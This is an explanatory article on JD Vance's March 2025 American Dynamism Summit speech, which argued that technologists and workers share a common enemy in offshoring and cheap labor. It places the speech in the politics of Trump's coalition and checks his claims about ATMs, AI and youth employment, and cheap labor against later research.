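# JD Vance's speech at the American Dynamism Summit, March 18, 2025

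## What was this speech, and what led up to it?

On March 18, 2025, Vice President JD Vance gave the opening keynote at the American Dynamism Summit, a yearly conference that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds in Washington, DC. He told an audience of technology founders and investors that they and the working-class populists in Donald Trump's coalition had a common enemy in some 40 years of economic policy that moved American factories abroad and made companies dependent on cheap labor. He argued that new technology, including artificial intelligence, would make American workers more productive and better paid, so Americans should stop fearing it and try to dominate it.

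Vance took the stage in the ballroom of the Waldorf Astoria hotel just before 9:30 in the morning, according to Andrews (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of March 18, 2025*. He spoke for about 24 minutes, according to the timed transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Mathews (2025) reported in *JD Vance has a message for Silicon Valley* that the audience included founders whose companies Andreessen Horowitz had funded, in fields such as aerospace, defense, public safety and manufacturing. Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, sat in the front row, and Vance mentioned that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was there for part of the day.

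### Vance and his hosts

Vance grew up in Middletown, Ohio, and became famous with *Hillbilly Elegy* (2016), a memoir of his working-class family. He also spent six years at three venture capital firms, according to Axios' *J.D. Vance's short career in venture capital* (2024). He started at Mithril Capital, a San Francisco firm of the billionaire Peter Thiel, who became his mentor. In 2017 he returned to Ohio to work for AOL co-founder Steve Case's firm, Revolution, where he helped launch the Rise of the Rest Seed Fund for startups outside the usual technology centers. He then co-founded his own firm, Narya Capital, in Cincinnati. According to Dwoskin and Zakrzewski's *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance*, he told potential backers at the time that AI was overhyped. In 2022 he won a seat in the US Senate, with Thiel as his largest donor.

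Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. The firm uses "American Dynamism" to describe its investments in companies that serve the national interest, such as defense, energy and manufacturing firms. The phrase comes from an essay by Katherine Boyle, a partner at the firm. *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025) describes how the idea grew over three years from that essay into a dedicated $600 million fund. The summit was in its third year. Many of the companies in this part of the firm's portfolio sell to the government, and the speakers listed beforehand in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) represented both sellers and buyers, with executives of SpaceX, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril and the general in charge of US Special Operations Command.

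Vance had known his hosts for years. Dwoskin and Zakrzewski reported that about two months before the 2016 election he attended a San Francisco dinner on the troubles of working-class America and the future of work, with Andreessen and Thiel among the guests, and that Boyle gave him a book party at her apartment. Andreessen also belongs to Rockbridge, a political donor network that Vance co-founded in 2019, according to The Nerd Reich's *JD Vance tech donor group, Rockbridge, seeks 'aristocracy'*, which drew on Washington Post reporting.

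Andreessen was also among the backers when Narya, Vance's venture firm, raised its first $93 million, according to Axios' *J.D. Vance launches VC fund for startups beyond Silicon Valley* (2020). In his 2025 financial disclosure, which ProPublica's *JD Vance* reproduces, Vance still listed between $500,000 and $1 million in that fund, plus a right to more than half of the carried interest (the cut of a fund's profits that goes to its managers). He listed no Andreessen Horowitz fund. The documented financial tie is therefore Andreessen's investment in Vance's fund, and Vance stood to gain as vice president if that fund did well.

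A less direct connection goes through Anduril. Shaw (2025) pointed out in *Vance Owns Investments in Companies Receiving Defense Contracts* that Vance kept a stake of $100,000 to $250,000 in the Rise of the Rest fund, which owns part of the company. Andreessen also backs Anduril. By July 2025 the company had received more than $220 million in federal contract actions under the new administration. Vance's share of any gain would be small, since the fund holds many companies and he owns a small part of it. Many senior officials have to sell holdings that pose a conflict of interest, but the rule exempts presidents and vice presidents.

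By the time of the summit, the firm's founders were also political allies of Trump. In July 2024 they announced their support for him, arguing that the Biden administration's moves on AI and cryptocurrency had helped large established companies and hurt startups. Horowitz said on a podcast that Trump was "the right choice" for "little tech", the pair's name for startups (Axios, *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump*, 2024). Mathews put their donations to a pro-Trump political committee at $2.5 million each. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, puts Andreessen's donations to one such committee over the 2024 campaign at $4.5 million. After the election, Trump chose Scott Kupor, the founders' first hire, to run the federal government's personnel office, and Andreessen spent much time at Trump's Florida club, as Fortune (2025) reported.

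### Which manifesto?

Andreessen missed the speech, and Vance told the audience that he apparently had the flu. Vance said he had been "very moved by Marc's manifesto from a few years ago about America." He did not give its title, but two of Andreessen's essays could fit. *It's Time to Build* (April 2020) blamed American shortages of basic goods early in the pandemic on an unwillingness to build. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) sets out broader beliefs about technology and growth.

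Vance was probably referring to the 2020 essay, *It's Time to Build*, though the wording alone can't settle it. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025), he follows the reference with "We are a nation of builders," and just before it he says he is using the word "builders" deliberately. "About America" and "a few years ago" also fit a five-year-old essay on American shortages better than a general creed only 17 months old. However, only the later essay has "manifesto" in its title, and Mathews took Vance's talk of "techno-optimists" as a nod to it.

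### The quarrel in Trump's coalition

Trump won in 2024 with the support of two groups that want different things. The techno-optimists believe that faster technological progress, with few restrictions, is the main source of human welfare. Their prominent figures in early 2025 included Andreessen and, most prominently, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The populist right puts workers, tariffs and low immigration first and distrusts large technology firms. Its best-known voice was Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. *In the Time of The Tech Bros* (Olsen, 2025) described the gap as partly one of temperament: the technologists are more optimistic about America's future and support legal immigration, while Trump's base cares about controlling immigration and traditional American ideals.

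The quarrel became public over immigration. Around the turn of the year, the two camps fought online over the H-1B visa, which lets US companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Technology firms use it to recruit engineers, while populists see it as another way to import people who will work for less. Nguyen's *JD Vance tries to mend the MAGA-Tech divide* recounts that Bannon publicly rebuked Musk over the visa. The two camps also disagreed over taxes and AI.

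Vance belonged partly to each camp. He had worked for Thiel and raised money from Andreessen, but he had also called for breaking up Google and praised Lina Khan, the Biden official who led antitrust cases against large technology companies. He said very little during the visa fight. *Can JD Vance Bridge the Tech-MAGA Divide?* (2025) described him as "studiously quiet" and counted the keynote as his first public intervention, but he had already answered the question once, in a post on X the day after a speech in Paris.

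### The Paris speech

Vance presented the keynote as a reply to critics of his Paris speech of February 11, 2025. He gave that speech on his first foreign trip as vice president, at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-hosted.

He began by changing the subject of the conference. He had not come to talk about "AI safety", he told the delegates, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Britain had hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has him setting out four points:

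1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States wanted to be the partner other countries choose as they adopt the technology.
2. Too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off."
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would not let American AI become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it creates jobs in the United States.

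On the last point, he flatly predicted that AI "will never replace human beings." Five weeks later in Washington, he was more careful and acknowledged that innovation sometimes disrupts the labor market.

Vance spent much of the rest complaining about Europe. He objected to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and to its privacy law, which he said leaves small firms with endless legal costs and drives some of them to block European users. He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also argued that AI needs reliable power and good chips, and that too many of America's friends were deindustrializing while driving power off their grids, a theme he would develop at the American Dynamism Summit.

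Vance's most widely repeated line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." It would be won "by building", he said, giving power plants and chip factories as examples (Washington Times, 2025). Near the end he qualified this, saying his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", "but focus matters", and the focus for now had to be on opportunity. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* judged that he had walked his position back "only a little". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave him more credit in *Emergency blog post*. He thought the remark was in some respects a stronger acknowledgment of the problem than the summit's leaked draft statement, but noted that Vance never quite said he would accept new regulation of any kind. Both readings are fair, because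 Vance acknowledged that there were risks but proposed nothing to deal with them.

Vance's suspicion of safety rules came from a concern about competition as well as a general dislike of regulation. Large AI companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and small ones often cannot, so a company that asks for regulation may be asking for protection from competitors. He told the delegates that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and he promised laws that would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field." Economists call the wider problem regulatory capture, and Brundage, who favors some safety regulation, agreed that it deserves attention. Vance had held this view since at least 2024, before he was on the ticket. Andreessen and Horowitz made a very similar case for supporting Trump, and also used the phrase "little tech". Vance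 may not have taken the view from them, because the populist right also distrusts large technology firms, and this is one of the few positions on AI that populists and tech investors could each hold for their own reasons.

The United States then refused to sign the summit's final statement, as Deseret News (2025) noted, citing Reuters.

### AI policy in March 2025

At home, the administration had removed the main federal policy on AI and had not finished writing its own. Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office.

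Three days later, Trump signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". Trump directed officials to look for measures taken under Biden's order that hindered this aim, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. He also gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. In Paris, Vance said the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The White House invited public comments in February and accepted them until March 15, three days before Vance's keynote.

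When Vance spoke at the summit, the administration had settled the direction of its policy but not most of the content. Some of Biden's measures had survived. In February, as far as Brundage knew, the conditions that Biden's administration had attached to new data centers were still in force.

### The journalist Vance did not name

Vance told the summit that his Paris speech had drawn "some pushback from people who are worried about the disruptive effects of AI." He said one journalist had suggested that the speech showed the tension between the "techno-optimists" and the "populist right" of Trump's coalition. He did not name the journalist or the publication, and the article remains unidentified.

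On February 12, the day after his speech in Paris, Vance replied on X to a post that raised the prospect of a conflict between him and Musk. National Catholic Register's *Vance Takes to 'Catholic Twitter' to Defend Position on AI Deregulations* quoted the reply. "I think this civil war is overstated," Vance wrote, though he admitted to "some real divergences between the populists and the techies." He explained his views on immigration and offshoring by his dislike of replacing American labor with cheap labor, and his views on technology by his liking for growth and productivity. He called the risks of AI either "overstated" or "difficult to avoid". He promised to try to write about the matter in detail. It is unknown whether the person he was answering was also the journalist he had in mind in March.

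The Free Press saw no tension in the Paris speech, calling it perhaps the best example yet of a "new MAGA fusionism", a mix of nationalism and techno-optimism. The same article quoted warm praise for the speech from Katherine Boyle, whose firm would host Vance five weeks later. Vance took a similar view at the summit, where he introduced himself as "a proud member of both tribes" and said that the idea of an inevitable clash between them rested on "a faulty premise".

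## How did Vance argue that technologists and workers are on the same side?

Vance rejected the premise that technology and workers compete, and he argued against it first with Catholic teaching. He quoted the opening of *Laborem exercens*, John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on human work (an encyclical is a pope's letter on doctrine), where the pope wrote that people must earn their bread through work and also help to advance science, technology and culture. Vance concluded that in a healthy economy technology "enhances, rather than supplants, the value of labor." The quoted line, though, is about what work adds to technology. When the pope discussed technology's effect on work later in the encyclical, he was warier than Vance. He called technology an ally of workers that can become almost an enemy when machines take their jobs.

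Vance thought there was "too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs", and he gave the cash machine as an example of an invention that had helped bank tellers. But he took the fear seriously. He said that whether people greet an invention with excitement or dread depends on what the economy is for, and that the populists "have an important point" about this.

Vance said that American yards built three Liberty cargo ships every two days during the Second World War. The whole country now builds about five commercial ships a year, he said, while China builds more than the rest of the world combined. He concluded that a country which sends its factories abroad stops inventing things at home, and that a rival as strong as China will certainly use AI to press its advantage, so America has to be "tech-forward". For workers, the closed factories meant not only lost pay but also what Vance called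 "a profound loss of personal and communal identity." He never directly stated the purpose he had in mind, but it seems to be that an economy should give people a part in making things as well as the means to buy them.

### Two grievances and a dinner

Vance said that the populists see people cut off from their jobs and communities, and leaders who think welfare can replace a job and a phone app can replace a sense of purpose. The tech optimists, he said, see a government that won't let them build. They know that a business in robotics, life sciences or energy ("the world of atoms") is harder to start than one in digital media, and they distrust anyone who looks to the government for help. This explains the bad feeling between the camps fairly well, because workers want the government to protect them, while tech builders want it to stop getting in their way.

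To show that he took workers' concerns seriously, Vance described a Silicon Valley dinner that he and his wife attended in 2016 or 2017 with the heads of some large technology companies. He told them he worried that America would soon be unable to support middle-class families on middle-class wages. Even if the economy produced enough wealth to cover people's houses and food, he said, losing their jobs would take away something dignified. The chief executive of a multibillion-dollar company, whom Vance did not name, replied that the loss of purpose didn't worry him. When Vance asked what would replace it, the man said, "Digital, fully immersive gaming." Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave because "these people are effing crazy."

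The audience laughed, and Vance assured them that most people in the room did not think like the chief executive. Vance believed that people who lost their jobs to automation would be worse off even if the government taxed the gains and sent them checks, so any deal between technologists and workers has to include jobs. The chief executive's view implied that the checks would be enough.

### The common enemy

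Vance blamed the government "of the last 40 years" for both grievances, and in particular two "conceits" that American leaders held about globalization.

One belief Vance rejected was that a country can keep designing products while sending the manufacturing elsewhere. Under this view, rich countries would move up to more valuable work while poor ones made the simple things. An iPhone could be designed in Cupertino and built in Shenzhen, and the American who lost a factory job could "learn to code." Vance said that designers and manufacturers work together, share intellectual property and methods, and sometimes share key employees, so the places that do the manufacturing get good at design too. He argued that other countries improved at the simple work and then caught up in the more valuable work, leaving America "squeezed from both ends."

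Vance also rejected the idea that cheap labor is a benefit. He called such labor "a crutch" that inhibits innovation, and then a drug. He argued that a company that can cut costs by hiring cheaper workers has less reason to invent a better way of working. He applied this argument both to factories that moved abroad and to immigrants who came to work for low wages. He claimed that productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported cheap labor, naming Canada and the UK.

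Vance argued that technologists and workers have "the same enemy" because offshoring and low-wage immigration hurt both. They took workers' jobs or held down their pay, and they took away inventors' customers, since a firm with cheap workers has little need for better machines. His remedy was innovation, "because, in the long run, it's technology that increases the value of labor." He cited interchangeable parts and Ford's moving assembly line as precedents.

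### The program

Vance put tariffs first, saying that they protect American jobs and the value of American labor, and that they work best alongside technology. He argued that tariffs protecting the car industry, combined with advanced robotics and cheaper energy, would let a well-paid American worker produce enough to compete on price. He credited the administration with 9,000 new auto jobs in the previous month and with new plans from Honda, Hyundai and Stellantis.

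Second, Vance discussed immigration enforcement, which he tied to his argument that firms should not use cheap labor as a crutch instead of becoming more productive. He said border crossings had fallen 94 percent.

His third aim was cheaper energy, and AI came into the program mainly as a reason to produce more electricity. Vance said that visiting business and government leaders from the United Arab Emirates kept saying that a country must lead in energy production to lead in AI, and that too few European allies understood this. He also praised the administration for relaxing environmental regulations the week before, as part of a broader promise to "slash regulations".

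Vance told the founders that the tax bill then before Congress was "especially critical for all of you." He wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent, restore full expensing for equipment and research, and extend it to factory construction. A company normally deducts the cost of a machine or building from its taxable income over many years. Full expensing lets it deduct the full cost in the first year, so the tax saving comes sooner and the investment costs less.

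The program offers tariffs and immigration enforcement to the populists, and lower taxes, cheap power and fewer rules to the technologists. Vance added the claim that each camp needs the other's half. He ruled out competing by dropping child labor laws or by paying Americans less than Chinese or Vietnamese workers. However, he proposed nothing specifically for people who lose their jobs to new technology, such as retraining or a share in the profits. Expensing also makes machines cheaper whether they help workers or replace them.

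Vance said very little about defense, although many people in the audience sold weapons. He said that deindustrialization endangers national security and that innovation "saves troops' lives on the battlefield". He acknowledged the defense companies present in half a sentence and mentioned "the war of the future" near the end.

### Gaps in the argument

Vance asked people not to fear that AI will replace jobs, but later in the speech he welcomed ordering kiosks, which replace cashiers, though they may help cooks. Opponents of a higher minimum wage often warn that it leads companies to automate, so that McDonald's, for example, buys more kiosks. Vance declined to take a side on the minimum wage, but he said that companies innovating "in the absence of cheap labor is a good thing."

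Vance could reasonably reply that he meant labor as a whole, not every job. Where workers are scarce, a restaurant that installs kiosks frees its cashiers for jobs in which they produce and earn more. Limits on immigration could create that kind of scarcity. But a minimum wage raises the price of labor without making workers scarce, so a replaced cashier may have no better job to go to. The reply works less well for AI than for kiosks, because a company will buy an AI system if it costs less than an employee, however many people are looking for work. Software that does a junior accountant's job for a few dollars is a kind of cheap labor, and Vance did not explain why workers should prefer it to cheap labor in Shenzhen.

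Vance also conceded a lot by saying "in the long run." Technology can raise a country's wages over 30 years while a machinist who loses a job at 55 never earns as much again. Vance acknowledged disruption but said little about it. In his defense, tariffs and immigration limits are meant to sustain demand for American workers while the technology spreads, and rejecting AI would not save their jobs if Chinese competitors adopted it. The workers' protection therefore depends on whether tariffs bring back factory jobs.

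Vance later came to worry about who gets the gains from AI. *J.D. Vance, Ownership Advocate* (Hand, 2026) quoted him in July 2026 on what he called the technology's fundamental challenge. He said AI would create a lot of wealth, but if only one part of the population received it, "you're going to have communism." He recommended another encyclical, Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum* (1891), for the idea that workers need some say in what happens to them. He had not mentioned either point to the investors in 2025.

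The largest gap in Vance's argument about a common enemy is that two groups can suffer from the same policy and still want opposite things from the next one. An investor in AI benefits when a company needs fewer people for the same work, at the expense of the workers it no longer needs. Vance half admitted this when he said it was "time to align the interests of our technology firms" with those of the country, which implies that they did not already match. He also left out the H-1B visa, the subject of that winter's quarrel, and his policy remarks on immigration covered only illegal immigration. He said that too many American firms had become addicted to cheap labor but put most of the blame on government, even though technology companies had chosen to build their products in places like Shenzhen.

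Vance's claim that technologists and workers are on the same side best fits the people he was addressing, who were an unusual group of technologists. He praised them for building in America when they could have based themselves in China or Southeast Asia, and a firm that opens an aircraft or weapons factory in Ohio has to hire machinists and electricians there. Companies like these do share an interest with workers. But Vance made his claim about AI in general, and a shared interest is much harder to find between office workers and the companies that sell AI to do office work.

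### Reception in March 2025

Reporters mostly covered the keynote as an attempt to make peace. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* described it as an effort to reconcile Musk's side of the coalition with Bannon's, and other outlets ran nearly the same headline. NOTUS also noted that Vance was reassuring the technologists, many of whom worried that an administration so attached to factories was looking backward. He told them that bringing manufacturing home would speed up innovation.

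NOTUS added that economists had warned that Trump's policies could hurt American consumers. Their objection is mainly to the program's effect on prices and doesn't address Vance's claim that investors and workers want the same thing. It is unclear whether any economist addressed that claim at the time, or whether Bannon, whose followers Vance most needed to persuade, ever answered the speech. The transcript marks laughter at the gaming story but applause only at the beginning and the end, though this may reflect the transcriber's habits as much as the audience's mood.

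### Did the two camps stay together?

By the summer of 2026, at least one conservative writer thought a closely related alliance, between technologists and social conservatives, had failed. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, wrote that it began and ended in 2025. He started from a February 2025 talk in which Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz proposed a partnership between technology and the family, with technology making it easier to work from home and lowering the cost of education. A year later, Ehrett argued, the technology industry was setting the priorities and social conservatives had a secondary role. He pointed to wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling, and above all AI. He thought the collapse was inevitable because the two sides have incompatible ideas of what a human being is.

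Ehrett's essay is only partial evidence against Vance's argument about wages, because abortion pills and gambling have no bearing on that argument. But the disagreement Ehrett describes resembles the one at Vance's dinner. Vance presented the chief executive who would replace work with games as an oddity. If Ehrett is right, the disagreement between that man and the Vances divides the whole alliance.

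Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, counted three conservative camps on AI. One of them, the Skeptics, comes mostly from the religious and populist right and worries that AI will displace American workers and reshape the economy around the interests of large technology firms. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity, and the governors of Florida and Utah have voiced similar concerns. So some prominent Republicans had heard the case for optimism and rejected it. Nicastro observed, though, that the Skeptics' proposals are vague on jobs and focus on issues such as data center construction and children's access to chatbots.

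*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the "Tech Right" and the "MAGA Populists" as separate groups. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each to a network of political committees that supports light regulation of AI. In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. People of all parties vote on such measures, so the results can't be attributed to the populist right alone, but they suggest the optimism Vance recommended had not spread very far.

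Vance's own emphasis also changed. In August 2026, while discussing help for the working class, he brought up Huey Long, the Depression-era Louisiana senator who campaigned to redistribute wealth. York (2026), in *JD Vance, Huey Long, and 2028*, found this striking in a Republican vice president. After the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, Vance told them on December 1, at Samford University in Alabama, to deal with economic insecurity. The Wall Street Journal's *Vance Embraces Economic Populism as Solution to GOP’s Political Woes* (2026) identified health care and wealth inequality as his main themes. The article, as excerpted in Political Wire's *JD Vance Embraces Economic Populism* (2026), treated this as a return to the issues that had made him famous and a first step toward a platform for 2028.

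Vance's diagnosis was a "return", since he had told the investors much the same story about workers in 2025, but his remedy was new. At the summit he had relied on innovation to raise wages. At Samford, according to Allison (2026), in *Vance seeking to cast himself as the 'Real Donald Trump'*, he said that very high growth was going along with "a feeling of despair among so many Americans", and that half the country owns no stocks and owes more than it has. He called for action on health care, worker policy and family policy. He kept some of the older view, though. ABC News' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reported that he defended Trump's tariffs and said that "economic growth takes time to be felt".

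Trump praised the speech, but prominent conservatives called it "Obama-lite" socialism, according to *Vance Fires the First Shot in the War for the ’28 Nomination* (Spiering, 2026). *JD Vance’s Economic Populism Is Out of Step with American Workers* (McGillis, 2026) argued that the tariffs had raised prices without reviving factory employment, and that even blue-collar workers had turned against them. By then the quarrel had spread beyond populists and technologists. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Fight Rages in GOP as Vance Embraces Populist Message* (2026), described a Republican Party choosing between Vance's populism and the free-market principles it held before Trump.

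Vance's opponents on the left come closest to arguing that the alliance survives, though they mean it as an accusation. *Behind Vance's new pivot* (Norman, 2026) connected his populist turn to a plot by the "PayPal Mafia", the circle of former PayPal executives around Thiel and Musk. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) called his doubts about AI a "half-skeptical act". Showing that there was a plot would take much better evidence than a politician's change of tone, but Vance did stay close to the investors on policy. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI down and said that Americans "should not be scared", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). He also called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", which is close to what he had said in Paris.

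At Samford he sounded much less hopeful about the technology. He warned that AI could "turn us into wage slaves in our own country", according to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of news coverage that credits the line to USA Today and Geo News. He also complained that the people behind nearly every powerful model are "extremely progressive", with the possible exception of Musk. Most likely, Vance still has friends among the investors and shares their dislike of regulation, but no longer expects innovation alone to win over the workers.

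## Does the evidence support what he said about AI, jobs and cheap labor?

Vance supported his argument with claims about bank tellers, AI, immigration and factories. His optimism about AI has held up so far for the workforce as a whole, and he was right that a shortage of workers can push companies to invent. The evidence is much weaker that new technology leads to more and better-paid jobs, which is the part of his argument that matters most to workers.

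### Cash machines

Vance said that people in the 1970s feared the cash machine would replace bank tellers, but that it made tellers more productive. He said the financial sector now has more people "working in customer service" than it had then, and that they do more interesting work for more money. Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025) summarized this as a net benefit to bank tellers. But Vance counted everyone in financial customer service, a wider group that includes call center staff.

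The economist James Bessen tells the best-known version of the story. Cash machines took over handing out money, so a branch needed fewer tellers and cost less to run. Banks then opened more branches to win customers, and the remaining tellers spent more time selling and advising. Bessen reported that the average city branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004.

If tellers per branch fall from 20 to 13, the number of branches has to increase by 54 percent (20 ÷ 13 = 1.54) to keep the number of tellers the same. Bessen put the increase in city branches at 43 percent, which leaves about 93 tellers for every 100 before. So new branches made up for most of the loss. Some of those branches would probably have opened anyway, because during the same period the states and then Congress lifted limits on where banks could have branches.

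Vance left out the later decline in teller jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s and about 350,000 in 2023, after customers had started banking on their phones and banks had closed branches. A cash machine does one of a teller's tasks, while a phone app removes most reasons to visit a branch. AI could have either effect. A program that drafts letters for an insurance clerk is like the cash machine, and one that settles claims by itself is more like the app.

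Vance's statement is probably true as he worded it, but it is a weak claim because the United States has about twice as many jobs as it had in the early 1970s. It was also about 15 years out of date as reassurance for tellers and similar workers.

### AI and young workers

When Vance played down the fear that AI would replace jobs instead of augmenting them, there was little data on how AI was affecting employment. By the fall of 2026, researchers in the United States, France and Canada had published large studies. All three studies compared jobs that are "exposed" to AI, meaning AI could do or help with many of their tasks, with less exposed jobs. They measured changes from around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

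*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, looked at permanent contracts that started or ended in France. It used a language model to rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation (Le Monde Informatique, *IA générative*). Statistics Canada used its labor force survey, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

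| Country | Young workers | What changed after November 2022 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ages 22–25 | Employment, to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | Ages 21–29 | Permanent hires, to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Ages 15–29 | Hiring rate, to August 2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

None of the three studies found mass job losses. Total employment in the American sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. French firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

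Young Americans have done worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell to 89 percent of its earlier level in the more exposed jobs and rose to 110 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (89/110 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You’re (not) Hired*, reports a similar result from government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, shows the same split by age among customer service representatives, the kind of worker Vance used as a reassuring example.

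The companies mostly did this by hiring fewer people, without firing more. In the United States, workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. In France, 23 percent fewer of young people's permanent contracts ended in the most exposed occupations, and 6 percent fewer in the least exposed. People are keeping these jobs, so fewer open up for newcomers. The 28 percent fall in French hiring therefore overstates the loss of jobs, because part of it comes from lower turnover.

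Canada doesn't fit the pattern. Hiring of young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs that AI might take over. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thought firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown in both exposed and unexposed jobs. But the Bank of Canada found that since 2019 unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed jobs, with little difference in how often people leave or lose such jobs. That is closer to the American and French results, though a trend measured from 2019 may have begun before ChatGPT.

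Only the American study offers much evidence on augmentation and replacement, because it also looks at how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these data to occupations. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much people handed tasks over. In occupations where people mostly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible reason is that AI can reproduce what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, but not yet what they learn from years on the job.

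So AI is probably helping some workers and replacing others. The French study can't separate the two effects because its measure combines tasks AI can perform with tasks it can assist. The Canadian study does separate jobs AI might take over from jobs it might help with, but its categories are based on what the technology could do, not how companies use it.

It is also unclear how much of the American gap AI caused. Employment growth for young workers was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who went to college. This could be because young graduates are struggling for some other reason, or because AI mainly affects the jobs that graduates do. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could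 be due to chance. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation "flawed" in their reply to an earlier version of the study. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. They replied in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that exposed young workers were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is probably part of the cause, since the losses are largest where people hand tasks to it, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

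Vance also said that innovation raises wages. In the American data, the changes have shown up in employment and not in base pay, though base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. The cash machine has another weakness as a model for AI. Tellers kept their jobs because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Genre and Parpais reported on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise their productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but did not expect to cut prices significantly. If prices stay the same, customers have little reason to buy more, and a firm whose workers each produce more will need fewer of them.

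In his July 2026 remarks on who gets the gains from AI, Vance also summed up Leo XIII's encyclical as "Give normal people some power in this system," and he thought AI called for the same. As Hand quoted him, he wanted people to have control over what their children see and over the economic forces that AI releases. He also wanted them to be sure they wouldn't end up unable to buy a home while "some other guy owns 35 mansions".

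Al Majalla's *The intellectual odyssey of JD Vance* interpreted this as an argument for unions. Vance's words could also mean something much milder, such as parental controls and cheaper housing. A month earlier, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) had found it unclear how his thinking might become policy, although Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on workers. Unions would help only some of those workers, because they represent people who have jobs, and the people harmed so far are mostly those who weren't hired.

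### Cheap labor and invention

Vance said cheap labor holds back innovation and has a "very direct" connection to weak productivity in countries such as Canada and the UK. Research can test both claims.

In 2010, the economist Daron Acemoglu worked out the conditions under which a shortage of workers encourages innovation. If output Y depends on the number of workers L and the level of technology θ, the marginal product of labor, ∂Y/∂L, is what one more worker adds to output. In a competitive market, it sets the wage. Acemoglu calls a technology strongly labor-saving if improving it reduces what an extra worker adds (∂²Y/∂L∂θ < 0). A shortage of workers makes such a technology more valuable, so firms develop more of it. But if better technology increases what an extra worker adds, a shortage discourages innovation, because there are fewer people to use it.

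Vance wanted scarce labor to bring about technology that makes workers more valuable. In Acemoglu's model, scarcity instead encourages technology that makes an extra worker less valuable. Wages may still rise, because scarcity raises them directly and, over decades, new technology also creates new kinds of work. But Vance treated more innovation and more valuable labor as if one always led to the other.

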